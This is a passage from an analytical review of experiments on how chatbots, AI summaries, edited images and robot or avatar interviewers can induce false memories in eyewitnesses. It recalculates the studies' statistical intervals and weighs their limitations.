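Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories induced by the generative chatbot lasted. The chatbot group averaged 1.84 false memories a week later, almost exactly the same as on the first day. Over that week, though, the average rose from 0.54 to 1.02 in the group without an interview and from 1.08 to 1.46 in the survey group, which narrowed their gap with the chatbot group. Both increases were statistically significant.

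The paper gives no margins of error for these leads. The intervals that follow are calculated here, from the published means, standard deviations and group sizes, with the usual approximation for two independent groups:

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is a group's standard deviation and n its size. On the first day, the generative chatbot led the survey by 1.82 − 1.08 = 0.74 false memories. The standard deviations were 1.24 and 0.821, with 50 people in each group, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.21, or about 0.41. The interval therefore runs from 0.33 to 1.15. A week later the lead was 1.84 − 1.46 = 0.38. With standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.06, and with 49 and 48 people, the margin is about 0.45 and the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.83.

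A week after the interview, the data are compatible with the chatbot group having no lead over the survey group in false memories, and also with a lead as large as the original one. Chan and colleagues' test of this comparison, in their supplementary material, found no statistically significant difference (P = 0.148, where researchers usually want less than 0.05). The chatbot group's lead over people who had no interview fell from 1.28 to 0.82, but the interval, about 0.36 to 1.28, still excluded zero. As a ratio, it fell from 3.4 to 1.8. News coverage has repeated the larger ratio. As late as October 2026, IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article, reported that the chatbot's witnesses had three times as many false memories as the control group, without mentioning the results a week later.

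False memories may have increased in the other groups through ordinary forgetting, since a person who no longer remembers how the robbers arrived may answer yes when asked about a car. The first memory test may also have contributed. Everyone who took it, including the people who had not been interviewed, answered questions about whether they had seen a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. A week later those ideas would have felt familiar, and some participants may have concluded from this that they came from the video. Chan and colleagues also suspect that participants confused the sources of their memories. Loftus's direct questions about absent objects may have had a similar small effect.

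If the first test acted as a suggestion, it contaminated the baseline measured a week later, and the lead of 0.82 understates the interview's effect. A group tested only after a week would have shown whether the first test had this effect. Loftus's students in 1975 took their test only once. Her rate for presupposed objects was 29.2 percent, the same as the survey group's after a week. Chan and colleagues present the match as support for their findings, but her baseline was 8.4 percent and theirs had risen to 20.4 percent, so the misleading questions added 20.8 percentage points in 1975 and only 8.8 in the survey group.

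The claim that the chatbot's false memories were more stable also needs care. The average could stay the same even if some people lost a false memory of the car and gained one of the tattoo. The survey group's rise was significant and the generative chatbot group's was not, but establishing that the two groups changed by different amounts would require a direct test of the difference between the changes.

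### What the feedback added

The generative chatbot differed from the survey in three ways: it was a chat instead of a form, it claimed to be working for the police, and it commented on the answers. The pre-scripted chatbot differed from the survey only in the first two, so the generative chatbot's overall lead over the survey can be split into a part associated with the comments and a part associated with the other two differences. The intervals are calculated as before.

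| Step | What it adds | Same day (95% interval) | A week later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interview to survey | Misleading questions | 0.54 (0.21 to 0.87) | 0.44 (0.00 to 0.88) |
| Survey to pre-scripted chatbot | Chat format and police role | 0.26 (−0.16 to 0.68) | −0.04 (−0.49 to 0.41) |
| Pre-scripted to generative chatbot | Comments on the answers | 0.48 (−0.01 to 0.97) | 0.42 (−0.05 to 0.89) |

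The comments added about half a false memory per person, and this effect, unlike the lead over the survey, hardly faded in a week. But it is uncertain. The paper's test, which compares ranks instead of averages and suits such lopsided data better than the intervals do, gives P = 0.0395 on the first day and P = 0.100 after a week. The first-day result also depends on how strictly one corrects for making six comparisons, since with that many a difference can look significant by luck. Chan and colleagues name a strict correction (Bonferroni) in their methods and a more lenient one (Benjamini–Hochberg) in their results. The published figure comes from the lenient one. Converting it to the strict one gives about 0.2, which would not be significant. The lead over the survey would still be significant, but only just, at about 0.046.

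Fifty people per group is a small sample for detecting an effect of this size, so the weak statistical evidence doesn't show that feedback is harmless. The difference was in the same direction as the one Zaragoza and colleagues found with a human interviewer in 2001.

Chan and colleagues' second explanation is that a chatbot engages people more than a form does, so they absorb the false details better. Their results give this little support, because the pre-scripted chatbot was also interactive, yet after a week its group had about as many false memories as the survey group. The intervals are wide enough that interactivity could have a modest effect, but the results can be explained without one.

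The chatbot's comments judged the answer, repeated the false detail in new words and often added details to it. Each of these has increased false memories in experiments with human interviewers, or is likely to. The experiment also doesn't show that an LLM was needed. A script that replied "that is consistent with the evidence" after every wrong answer might have increased false memories as much, but no group received one, and no group talked to a generative chatbot that stayed neutral. The experiment can therefore compare an interviewer that gives misleading feedback with one that gives none, but it can't show whether generative chatbots differ from simpler programs in their effect.

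### Confidence

False memories are more dangerous in court when the witness is sure of them. Chan and colleagues scored confidence by subtracting 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so a hesitant 5 scored 1 and a "definitely yes" (7) scored 3. On the first day, all three interviewed groups scored higher than the group without an interview, with no reliable differences among the three. After a week, only the generative chatbot group still scored significantly higher than the group without an interview (1.12 against 0.68). It also scored higher than the pre-scripted chatbot group (0.79), but its difference from the survey group was just short of significant (P = 0.054).

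These scores are hard to interpret because most of the averages are below 1. An answer that counts as a false memory can't score less than 1, so the averages must include zeros, most likely from people who had no false memories. A group with more such people gets a lower confidence score even if everyone who misremembered was equally sure. Part of the gap in confidence therefore probably reflects the gap in the number of false memories.

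The interviews did not make people more confident in general. On the first day, the four groups' average confidence scores for things that really were in the video did not differ significantly, ranging from 2.14 to 2.28.

### Memory, belief or deference

The test can't show whether participants actually remembered a car. It named each false detail for participants to rate, and they never described the robbery in their own words. They also did not say whether they could picture the car, or whether they had learned of it from the video or the chatbot.

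The police role makes deference more likely than in a typical misinformation experiment. Participants believed the system had access to records of the case and other witnesses' statements. If it told them that a robber had a tattoo, they could reasonably conclude that the robber probably had one, and might tick "yes" even though the question was about what they saw. Their answer would then reflect a changed belief rather than a false memory. The answers persisted a week later, when participants filled in a separate online survey without the police chatbot. This counts somewhat against pure compliance, but a changed belief could also last a week.

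All the suggested details were about one short film, and two of them, the car and the backpack, are things people expect in a robbery. Other details might give quite different rates, as the five objects in Loftus's 1975 film did. The results concern only false memories of details, such as a brown hoodie, in a robbery that people had seen, not false memories of whole events.

The experiment also doesn't show whether AI misleads witnesses more than people do, because no human interviewer asked the same questions and gave the same feedback.

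### Ordinary chatbots and later experiments

The experiment measured how witnesses respond when a chatbot approves their false answers. The researchers decided in advance how often it would do so, so the results don't show how often chatbots approve false answers by default. The age of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, therefore matters less than it would in a test of the model's default behavior. An ordinary chatbot also differs from a supposed police system because it usually has no record of the event a user is describing. It can agree with the user's mistake or invent a detail, but it has no case file to cite unless it makes one up.

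A chatbot interview can help memory if the questions are neutral. Dando and Adam, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), tested a chatbot that asks witnesses plain questions modelled on British police guidance. Ten minutes after an event, the chatbot put these questions to some of ninety mock witnesses and a person put them to others, while the rest had no early interview. A week later, an interviewer questioned all of them in depth. Those who had talked to the chatbot recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those questioned in person and 38.2 for those with no early interview. Accuracy was 88.9, 89.9 and 85.2 percent respectively. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which group invented the most details, but the gain in correct details over having no early interview is large. Recalling the event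 early probably strengthened the memory, and the chatbot introduced no false information that could interfere with it.

In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), questions written by an LLM drew more correct details per question from children who had witnessed a staged event, but also more errors about the event's central details. Chan and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, so their experiment can't measure how often a model would ask a misleading question unprompted.

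No independent team appears to have published a replication of the robbery experiment by December 2026. The MIT team has run two follow-ups, one with altered images and videos and one with a chatbot that discusses an article, but neither repeats the police interview. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes an experiment at Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which false AI summaries distorted people's memory of a video. This is useful evidence from another group, but the participants read a text instead of being interviewed.

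In the closest later study, *Tell Me What I Missed* (2026), Zhou, Gong and colleagues showed 28 people a 36-second security video of an ambiguous robbery and, 15 minutes later, asked them to write a witness statement with the help of GPT-4. Thirteen used the model without special instructions. The other 15 used a version instructed to follow an eyewitness-interview protocol, with open questions and no leading ones. An hour after writing the statement, both groups answered 50 factual questions about the video. On average, people who had used the ordinary model got 24.23 right, and those who had used the guided one got 24.20.

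Zhou and colleagues did find that people who had used the ordinary model judged the intruder more harshly, but the groups did not differ on the other three measures of interpretation. The study is too small to rule out a difference in memory, because the two groups' true averages could plausibly differ by about three questions in either direction. It also had no group that wrote without AI, so it could not detect a distortion of memory that both versions of the model caused equally.

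## Experiments comparing conversation with AI summaries, images and video

In the robbery experiment, Chan and colleagues found more false memories among people who talked with a generative chatbot than among those who took a written survey. But the chatbot gave people more false content, because its comments repeated the false details and built on them. No group read those comments as plain text, so the extra false memories could have come from the conversation or from the additional false content. This matters because people often encounter an AI's mistakes without a conversation, in a meeting summary, a retouched photograph or a video clip.

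### A misleading chat against a misleading summary

In *Slip Through the Chat*, members of the same MIT team, again including Loftus, directly compared conversations with AI summaries (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). They gave each of 180 people one of three articles to read, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. The participants then did a short unrelated task and were randomly assigned to five groups of 36. One group did nothing more. Two groups read a summary of the article by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two discussed the article with the same model. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got one that mixed false points with the facts.

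Participants took the memory test immediately afterwards, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. They saw 15 points, ten from the original article and five false, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each had appeared in the article. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

This test separates memory from belief better than the one in the robbery experiment, where witnesses who had come to believe in the getaway car might say they saw it. Here, people who believed a false point had no reason to say yes unless they also thought it came from the article, and people who had no idea could answer "unsure". But participants could still say yes without remembering the point if they assumed that a chatbot discussing the article was probably drawing on it. The experiment also measured memory for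 a text, which may work differently from memory for an event.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points of any group and recognised the fewest true ones. An undated blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, reports that their rate of false memories was 2.92 times the rate in the group that had only read the article. This is close to the same-day ratio of 3.4 in the robbery experiment. However, a ratio alone gives little indication of how many false memories people had, since a rise from 5 to 15 percent and a rise from 30 to 88 percent are both roughly threefold.

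Talking to a chatbot was not harmful in itself. According to Hedrih, people who talked to an honest chatbot or read an honest summary had slightly fewer false memories than those who read the misleading summary.

Accounts differ on what the misleading summary did. The paper's abstract counts it as having increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase over the control and honest groups was too small to rule out chance. Both can be true, since an average can be higher without being reliably higher. Small groups make this likely. If scores varied as much as they did among people who used the generative chatbot in the robbery experiment, a difference between two groups of 36 would have to reach this size to be statistically significant:

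1.96 × 1.24 × √(2/36) ≈ 0.57 false memories out of five

In the robbery experiment, misleading questions in a plain survey added 0.54. A misleading summary could therefore have had an equally large effect without reaching significance. The experiment with summaries supports the claim that the misleading chat distorted people's memory of an article more than the misleading summary did, but it doesn't show that false text is harmless.

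### What else differed between the chat and the summary

The chat and the summary differed in more than whether the participant could reply. Everyone in the summary group reads the same text, but a chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, so one person may see a false point once, another four times, and a third not at all. The time people spend on the material also varies. Mitchell and Zaragoza found that repetition alone can increase false memories, especially when the context changes each time, as it often does in a conversation.

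Conversation also differs from reading a summary because people have to respond to what they are told. In an exchange quoted in the blog post, a participant and the chatbot were discussing shop security when the chatbot mentioned rumours that government grants for small shops were a pretext for building surveillance systems. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. Like Loftus's question about the barn, this introduced a false premise while asking the participant to think about something else. To answer, the participant had to reason about the grants as a form of surveillance and put the result in their own words. Producing the words oneself can affect memory, as Ackil and Zaragoza found with forced guesses.

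According to the blog post, conversation puts people in a cooperative frame of mind and lowers their defences. Repetition and the effort of replying could explain the result equally well. A sixth group, in which each member read the transcript of another participant's misleading chat, could have helped to decide between these explanations. These readers would have met the same falsehoods, in the same order and equally often, without taking part in the chat. If they made as many errors as the people who had chatted, taking part would add nothing beyond the content of the conversation.

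A long misleading document that kept repeating the same claim might create false memories as effectively as a chatbot. That possibility matters when comparing chatbots with other media, but it may not matter much to users, because real conversations include repetition and replies.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their true memories of the article than people in the honest groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this as a second kind of harm, in which the false material makes people doubt what they correctly remember. But some of the gap could simply be due to the misled group getting less practice. An honest summary or chat repeats the article's main points, which should strengthen memory of them and raise confidence, whereas part of a misleading chat is about things that are not in the article. A comparison with the group that read the article and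 did nothing more would better show whether the chatbot did any damage, because that group had no extra practice either. The misled group also recognised fewer true points than that group, which gives some support to the idea of real harm.

In the robbery experiment, the chatbot's lead over the survey shrank within a week. The article experiment took place in one sitting with no later test, so we don't know whether its lead would also have shrunk.

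### How accurate AI summaries of a video are

Written summaries had a much clearer effect in a larger experiment, described in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). Mattea Sim (Georgetown University), Yael Eiger (University of Washington) and Tadayoshi Kohno (Georgetown University) studied how often AI summaries contain errors and how those errors affect people who saw the original event. They began by auditing the summaries.

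They used two animated clips, each 25 seconds long, that are close descendants of the Datsun slides from 1978. A red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They asked for a neutral, factual summary of at least 300 words with no speculation. That produced 20 summaries, and each contained between seven and 21 mistakes:

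| Problem | Share of the 20 summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| No mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 95 |
| An error about a less important detail | 90 |
| An error about a critical detail | 65 |
| Invented material, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians | 60 |

According to ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026), the researchers also checked each summary against a list of 19 details that mattered to the story. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of them, or about ten. In one summary, the pedestrian moved slightly but did not enter the road.

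The audit shows that two widely available systems could miss the main event in a short, simple video while writing 300 words about it. Its figures are not a general error rate for AI summaries, because all 20 summaries describe nearly the same scene in response to the same request. A single weakness in how the models handle that scene could account for most of the missing collisions, and a different video might give a much better or worse result. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and both companies had released newer models by December 2026.

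### What a wrong summary did to memory

In the second part, participants watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and take a test of 12 questions, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The summary had named the right sign for some participants and the wrong one for others.

Reports give the number of participants as either 331 or 328. According to SmarterArticles, 331 people completed both sessions, and 328 remained after the researchers removed those who had failed attention checks.

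Sim and colleagues made the misleading summaries by taking AI-generated summaries, cutting the sentences about details that differed between the two clips, and inserting AI-generated text from other summaries. The sentences therefore sounded like a model's, but the researchers chose the errors. This let them control what each person read, which they could not have done with raw output, but it also means the experiment did not test the mistakes the audit found. The most common of those was omission, and a summary that leaves out the collision may affect memory quite differently from one that names the wrong sign. A reader who saw the car hit someone would surely notice that the summary had missed it, and might trust the rest less.

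The right sign was chosen by 83.6 percent of people who read an accurate summary and 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. These figures refer only to the question about the sign, although Neuroscience News presents them as accuracy for "key scene details". Participants remembered other things well, and 96.6 percent correctly answered whether it had been day or night.

The gap of 38.8 percentage points is close to the 34 points that Loftus, Miller and Burns found with the Datsun slides in 1978. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer figures are not evidence that text from an AI distorts memory more than the earlier study's paper questionnaire did.

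The experiment can't establish how much of the gap is harm, because every participant read a summary and there was no group to compare them with. The accurate summary reminded its readers of the right answer shortly before the test, and some of the 83.6 percent had probably forgotten the sign until they read it.

A rough calculation gives the possible range. Suppose that the same share of people follow the summary whichever sign it names, while everyone else answers from memory or guesses. The share who follow it is then equal to the gap between the groups:

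share who follow the summary = 83.6 − 44.8 = 38.8 percent

Without a summary, half of these people would have been right by guessing if they had all forgotten the sign, and all of them would have been right if they had all remembered it. Accuracy without a summary would therefore be between 64 and 84 percent, and the misleading summary would have lowered it by 19 to 39 percentage points. A drop in the lower part of that range seems more likely, because in the 1978 experiments, students who had read nothing about the sign were doing no better than guessing within two days.

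Even 19 points is a large effect for one wrong word in a summary, but some of the coverage overstates it. SmarterArticles says the misled group did worse than a coin toss. The group's accuracy was 44.8 percent, and if the two groups were about the same size, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 37 to 52 percent, so the result can't be distinguished from chance. ScholarPeer says everyone who read a summary with a wrong detail misremembered that detail, although nearly half of them chose the right sign.

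Some participants who had forgotten the sign may also have just trusted the summary, so the result is best read as evidence that answers about a detail were distorted, not as a rate of false memories.

The experiment also helps explain why the misleading summary in *Slip Through the Chat* seemed to have so little effect. Sim and colleagues had more than four times as many people in each group, assuming the groups were equal in size. They also waited at least a day before giving people the false information, while the MIT team waited a few minutes. A suggestion tends to work better when the original memory has faded and the test comes soon after the suggestion. The summary's weak effect may therefore be due to the conditions of the MIT experiment rather than to the use of text.

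### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. On average, this made no difference to how often they accepted the wrong sign, although knowing that chatbots make mistakes might have made people more sceptical of the AI version.

A large protective effect from the label looks unlikely, but a modest one remains possible, so Neuroscience News overstates the result by calling it "zero cognitive defense". If the researchers divided their participants evenly, about 80 people read a misleading summary under each label. With groups of that size, the experiment could have missed a change in accuracy of up to about 15 percentage points in either direction.

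The label was also a weak warning, because it named the author without mentioning that the summary might contain errors or giving readers a reason to doubt the road sign in particular. The comparison was with a summary attributed to a human, so the result can also be read as showing that people believed an AI's account about as much as a person's. This is a problem for organisations that rely on a human to catch an AI's mistakes. When an officer who was at the scene checks an AI-written report of it, reading the report can change the memory that the officer needs for the check. Whether it does so in practice would depend on when the officer reads the report and whether the footage is available.

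### Edited images and generated video

Pictures can also distort memory, and *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern about ordinary photo editing. Phones now remove passers-by or combine several shots into one, sometimes without the owner asking. Someone who later uses the picture to remember the day may see a scene that never happened.

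The researchers showed 200 people 24 images and gave them an unrelated task. They then showed each of four groups of 50 a different second set. The first group saw the original images again, the second saw AI-edited versions, the third saw AI-generated videos made from the original images, and the fourth saw AI-generated videos made from the edited ones. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects or surroundings. For example, some put more soldiers into a scene, and others removed visible effects of climate change.

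Videos made from edited images had the largest effect. People who watched them reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, which saw the original images twice, and their confidence in false memories was 1.19 times as high. When the edits concerned people, 45.3 percent of the memories the video group reported were false. Edits to the surroundings produced the largest relative increase, at 2.2 times the control rate.

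The ratios of 2.05 here and 3.4 in the robbery experiment don't show that conversation has a stronger effect than video, because their baselines may differ. The control group for the images saw the accurate versions a second time, much like the people who read an accurate summary of the car accident. That should have improved the control group's memory and made the 2.05 ratio larger.

The task also made source monitoring difficult. Participants saw two nearly identical pictures within a short time and had to remember which one contained the soldiers. They may have remembered the soldiers accurately but attached the memory to the wrong picture. Something similar could easily happen with a phone's photo library, where the edited version is the one people keep looking at.

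The MIT experiment didn't test whether pictures mislead people more than words do, because no group read a written description of the changes. An earlier experiment at University College Cork made that comparison, using deepfake clips from film remakes that don't exist. In a deepfake, AI puts one person's face on another's body. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that nearly 440 people saw the clips and around half had a distorted memory as a result. Short written descriptions of the same imaginary films worked about as well.

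A realistic clip may have had no advantage because people remember many public events, such as a film's release, without recalling how they learned of them. Participants needed only the idea that the film existed and some sense of having come across it before, and a sentence can provide both. The result fits the older implantation experiments, in which a doctored photograph of a balloon ride produced fewer false memories than a written description. An edited photograph may have more of an advantage when it replaces a picture the person has actually seen, because the two are easy to confuse.

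*AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which both deepfakes and AI-written texts gave people false memories of political scandals that never happened. Both also made people less willing to vote for the politicians concerned. As with the films, these were false memories of whole events, but participants would have known about the events only from the media. They therefore differ greatly from false memories of personal experiences, such as being lost in a mall.

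Across these experiments, realism seems to matter less than one might expect. A false detail has to be plausible and come in a form that the person can later mistake for the original. Text is often enough for that, and it is much cheaper to produce than images or video.

### Forgetting who had the idea

If conversation does have an effect of its own, one likely reason is that it mixes the chatbot's words with the user's. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can tell the two apart afterwards. The experiment contained no false information, so it measured confusion about sources without any effect from suggestion.

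Each of the 184 participants worked on eight problems, such as what to do about plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem they came up with five ideas of one to three words, either alone or with a chatbot in a panel beside the text editor. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again alone or with the chatbot. The four resulting combinations included chatbot ideas that participants wrote up alone and participants' own ideas that the chatbot helped write up.

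About a week later, participants saw 40 of their own sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they had worked on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or from work with the AI.

Participants were best at remembering whether an idea was theirs or the AI's when they had done everything themselves. By comparison, the odds of attributing an idea correctly were 95 percent lower when the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, and 86 percent lower when the participant had supplied the idea and the AI had helped with the sentence. Odds are the number of correct answers for every wrong one, so these percentages are not drops in accuracy. For example, a hypothetical participant who attributed 95 percent of the all-human ideas correctly would have odds of 19 to 1. Reducing those odds by 95 percent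 would leave 0.95 to 1, or about 49 percent correct, while reducing them by 86 percent would leave about 73 percent correct.

In the second result, some people must have credited the AI with ideas they had thought of themselves. This can't be explained by a habit of assuming an idea was their own whenever they couldn't remember where it came from, because that habit would have led them to the right answer. The habit could explain why people were accurate about work they had done alone and inaccurate about the chatbot's ideas. Having the AI involved at one stage made people's memory of the other stage less accurate.

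Participants were least accurate in the mixed cases, where the AI had helped with only the idea or only the sentence. When it had helped with both, they did better than the separate effects of each kind of help would predict, but still worse than when they had worked alone. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

Zindulka and colleagues suggest several reasons why people easily mistake a chatbot's contributions for their own. The text fits the user's problem, the user can edit it immediately, and it reads smoothly, which people tend to take as a sign that they have seen or written it before. These reasons also apply to conversations about the past. A person who describes an evening to a chatbot, accepts a detail from its reply and then retells the story in their own words is doing much the same thing as a person who writes up a chatbot's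 idea. If they forget within a week where the detail came from, they lose their best reason to doubt it.

That last step is an inference, because no participant in this experiment was remembering an event or was given a false detail. Someone who forgets that a chatbot suggested a recycling scheme is wrong about the source of an idea, which is different from misremembering an event. The experiment also had no group that worked with another person or copied ideas from a book, so it can't show that chatbots cause more of this confusion than other sources do. Psychologists had already found that people who brainstorm or remember things together later claim some of their partners' contributions as their own.

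## Is a chatbot more suggestive than a human interviewer?

An interviewer can be suggestive by making many suggestions, or by making suggestions that people readily accept. In the robbery experiment, Chan and colleagues measured only how readily people accepted suggestions, and they had no human interviewer for comparison. By December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared a language model with a human interviewer in this way. Zhou and colleagues considered including a human-led group in their study of witness statements but left it out because differences between interviewers would have made the results harder to interpret. They also thought earlier work had shown that language models can distort witnesses' memories.

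The nearest evidence comes from robots, animated characters and text with an AI's name on it, and the results conflict.

### The robot that misled nobody

In the best-known comparison, human interviewers misled eyewitnesses but a robot did not. Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime. Everyone played a trivia game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Then either NAO or a person interviewed them, with or without misleading information, and after more trivia they took a written memory test. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013), a hidden person controlled the robot, the robot and human interviewers used identical scripts, and Bethel's team told the humans to be "as robotic as possible".

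Misleading information from a person lowered memory scores by 0.83 standard deviations, which is a large effect. From the robot, it made no detectable difference. But the abstract gives no direct test of whether the two interviewers differed. The published test statistics, 2.79 for the person and 0.34 for the robot, allow a rough one:

(2.79 − 0.34) / √2 ≈ 1.73

Assuming both effects ran in the same direction and were measured equally precisely, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time. By a similar calculation, the robot's true effect could have been as large as two-thirds of a standard deviation. The experiment therefore suggests that the robot misled people less, but it is only weak evidence that the robot didn't mislead them at all.

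Interviewers given the same script may also conduct different interviews. In *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (2017), Buchanan analysed interviews from a similar experiment with children, in which a person again misled the witnesses and a robot did not. Both interviewers were meant to follow a standard protocol for questioning children, but the person asked more questions, gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement, and brought in outside knowledge, which the protocol forbids. Buchanan concluded that the robot put less social pressure on the children. If that is why the robot didn't mislead them, the result doesn't suggest that generative chatbots are safe, because they can praise a witness after every answer.

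### Machines that matched people

Another team, at National Taiwan University, judged a social robot to be as powerful an influence on memory as a human in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023). In two experiments with 120 people in all, the robot occasionally gave participants wrong words before a recognition test, and participants falsely remembered 77 percent of those words.

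The team adapted a procedure called social contagion. *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002) describes the original version, in which a participant and an accomplice of the researchers look at the same scenes and then take turns recalling what was in them. The accomplice names some things that weren't there, and the participant later reports them too. A source in this role is more like a fellow witness than an interviewer. A neutral word also gives the participant little to check a false memory against.

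*Eliciting Information from Adults* (Hsu, 2020) came closer to a police interview. Six weeks after watching a five-minute video, 102 adults answered six questions about it, two of which contained a false detail, such as a toy pig that a woman supposedly gave to a girl. A person questioned 53 of them face to face, and the other 49 were questioned by a cartoon avatar on a screen, which a hidden person operated and voiced. A day later, either the person or the avatar tested their memory.

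Participants reported the false detail in 35 percent of cases when a question had suggested it, and in 16 percent when the question had been neutral. It made no reliable difference whether the person or the avatar had made the suggestion. It also didn't matter whether participants thought a computer or a human was running the avatar, and they were almost evenly split on that. But judging by the spread of the errors, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 14 percentage points between the two interviewers, which is large compared with the 19 points that the misleading questions added.

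In Hsu's study, the avatar did seem to protect one group, the 36 participants who scored low on conscientiousness. Those who were interviewed by the person on both days accepted more false details than those who were interviewed by the avatar at least once. But this may be a fluke, because Hsu looked at several traits and each of the four combinations of interviewers had only a handful of these participants.

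The evidence on children is contradictory. Hsu describes a 2017 experiment by Hsu and Teoh in which an avatar misled children more than a person did, especially children with autism. In Buchanan's experiment, a robot misled children less than a person did. Hsu suggests that children trust avatars more than adults do, and Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports a study in which children, but not adults, went along with robots. Neither explains why Buchanan's robot did not mislead children.

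### The same words under different names

Robots and avatars differ from people in voice, face and manner. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) removed those differences. In three experiments, 296 volunteers studied pictures of household scenes and then answered two-option questions, such as whether a kettle was black or gray. On some questions, the computer underlined the answer that a partner had supposedly given. Some volunteers believed the partner was an image-recognition AI and others believed it was a person, but the researchers had simulated both.

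People followed the AI and the human to nearly the same extent. They conformed more to a partner described as right eight times out of ten than to one described as right six times, and this difference was the same for AI and human partners. In the first experiment, people rated their partner's reliability relative to their own, and they rated the AI higher than the human although both gave equally accurate answers. The higher rating did not clearly change their choices.

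This is the cleanest comparison of the two labels, but the partner's answer was on the screen when people chose, so it measures deference better than memory. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for changed beliefs. In two experiments with 1,223 people, a misleading article about economics influenced readers' reasoning whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author. In the road-sign experiment, labelling a summary as AI-written also made no detectable difference.

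Any scepticism about a machine may also wear off once people forget where a detail came from. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (2026), Metzger, Bühler and colleagues showed 101 people 84 trivia statements, each on one of six websites, half of which had AI-written content. On a surprise test, participants had essentially no memory that a statement had come from an AI site, and only a 12 percent chance of remembering that it had come from a human one. But they had hardly noticed the individual sites either, so a witness who has just spent twenty minutes with a chatbot would presumably remember the source better.

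Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. NAO was a quiet interviewer that witnesses knew from a trivia game, while Hsu's avatar spoke with a live human voice and questioned people whose memories had faded for six weeks. With samples this small, some disagreement would also arise by chance. The larger studies held the words constant and found little difference between a machine and a person, though none of them involved a conversation. The best guess seems to be that a chatbot and a human interviewer who say the same things are about equally suggestive.

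### Why the headline rates can't be ranked

It is tempting to skip these experiments and compare the best-known percentages. The police chatbot's 36.4 percent is higher than the 30.4 percent from the pooled implantation experiments, which seems to put the chatbot slightly ahead of human interviewers. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Police chatbot | Implantation by human interviewers | Hsu's person and avatar |
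|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (%) | 36.4 | 30.4 | 35 |
| Share of what | Answers about five details of a video | People with a memory of a whole childhood event | Answers about two details of a video |
| Baseline (%) | 10.8 | None comparable | 16 |
| Time from event to suggestion | Minutes | Years | Six weeks |
| Scoring | Rating above the midpoint of a scale | Coders' reading of a transcript | Spoken answer containing the false detail |

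How researchers count false memories can affect the measured rate more than whether a chatbot or a human asks the questions. In the robbery experiment, at least two-thirds of the people who talked to the generative chatbot accepted one or more false details, but no more than about one in nine can have accepted all five. Using the first figure would put the chatbot far above the implantation experiments, while using the second would put it far below them.

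Converting the results to a common unit doesn't solve the problem. The generative chatbot's same-day effect was about 1.2 standard deviations and the plain survey's was about 0.6, with Bethel's human interviewer between them at 0.83. But a standardised effect also depends on how plausible the false details are, how well people remember the event and how much they differ from one another. With a different film, the survey's effect could easily be larger than the human interviewer's.

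### What each kind of interviewer brings

A chatbot and a person differ in several features that could affect memory. For most of them, the evidence comes from human interviewers or doesn't exist:

| Feature | Evidence on whether it makes a machine more suggestive |
|---|---|
| Authority | Direct for a reputation for accuracy; missing for an official role |
| Rapport | Borrowed from human interviewers |
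| Feedback after every answer | Direct, but only against a chatbot that gave none |
| Repetition over many turns | Borrowed |
| Personal knowledge | Borrowed |
| Patience | Missing |
| Consistency | Direct for a remote-controlled robot; missing for language models |
| Number of people reached | Missing; inferred from how the technology works |

Authority probably works in much the same way for a chatbot and a human interviewer. Allan and colleagues found that a good reputation increases conformity to an AI and a person equally. No one has tested how much of the police chatbot's influence came from its supposed job, since both chatbots in the police experiment had the same job. But a real officer has powers that a chatbot lacks, and a nervous witness may want to please someone sitting across the table.

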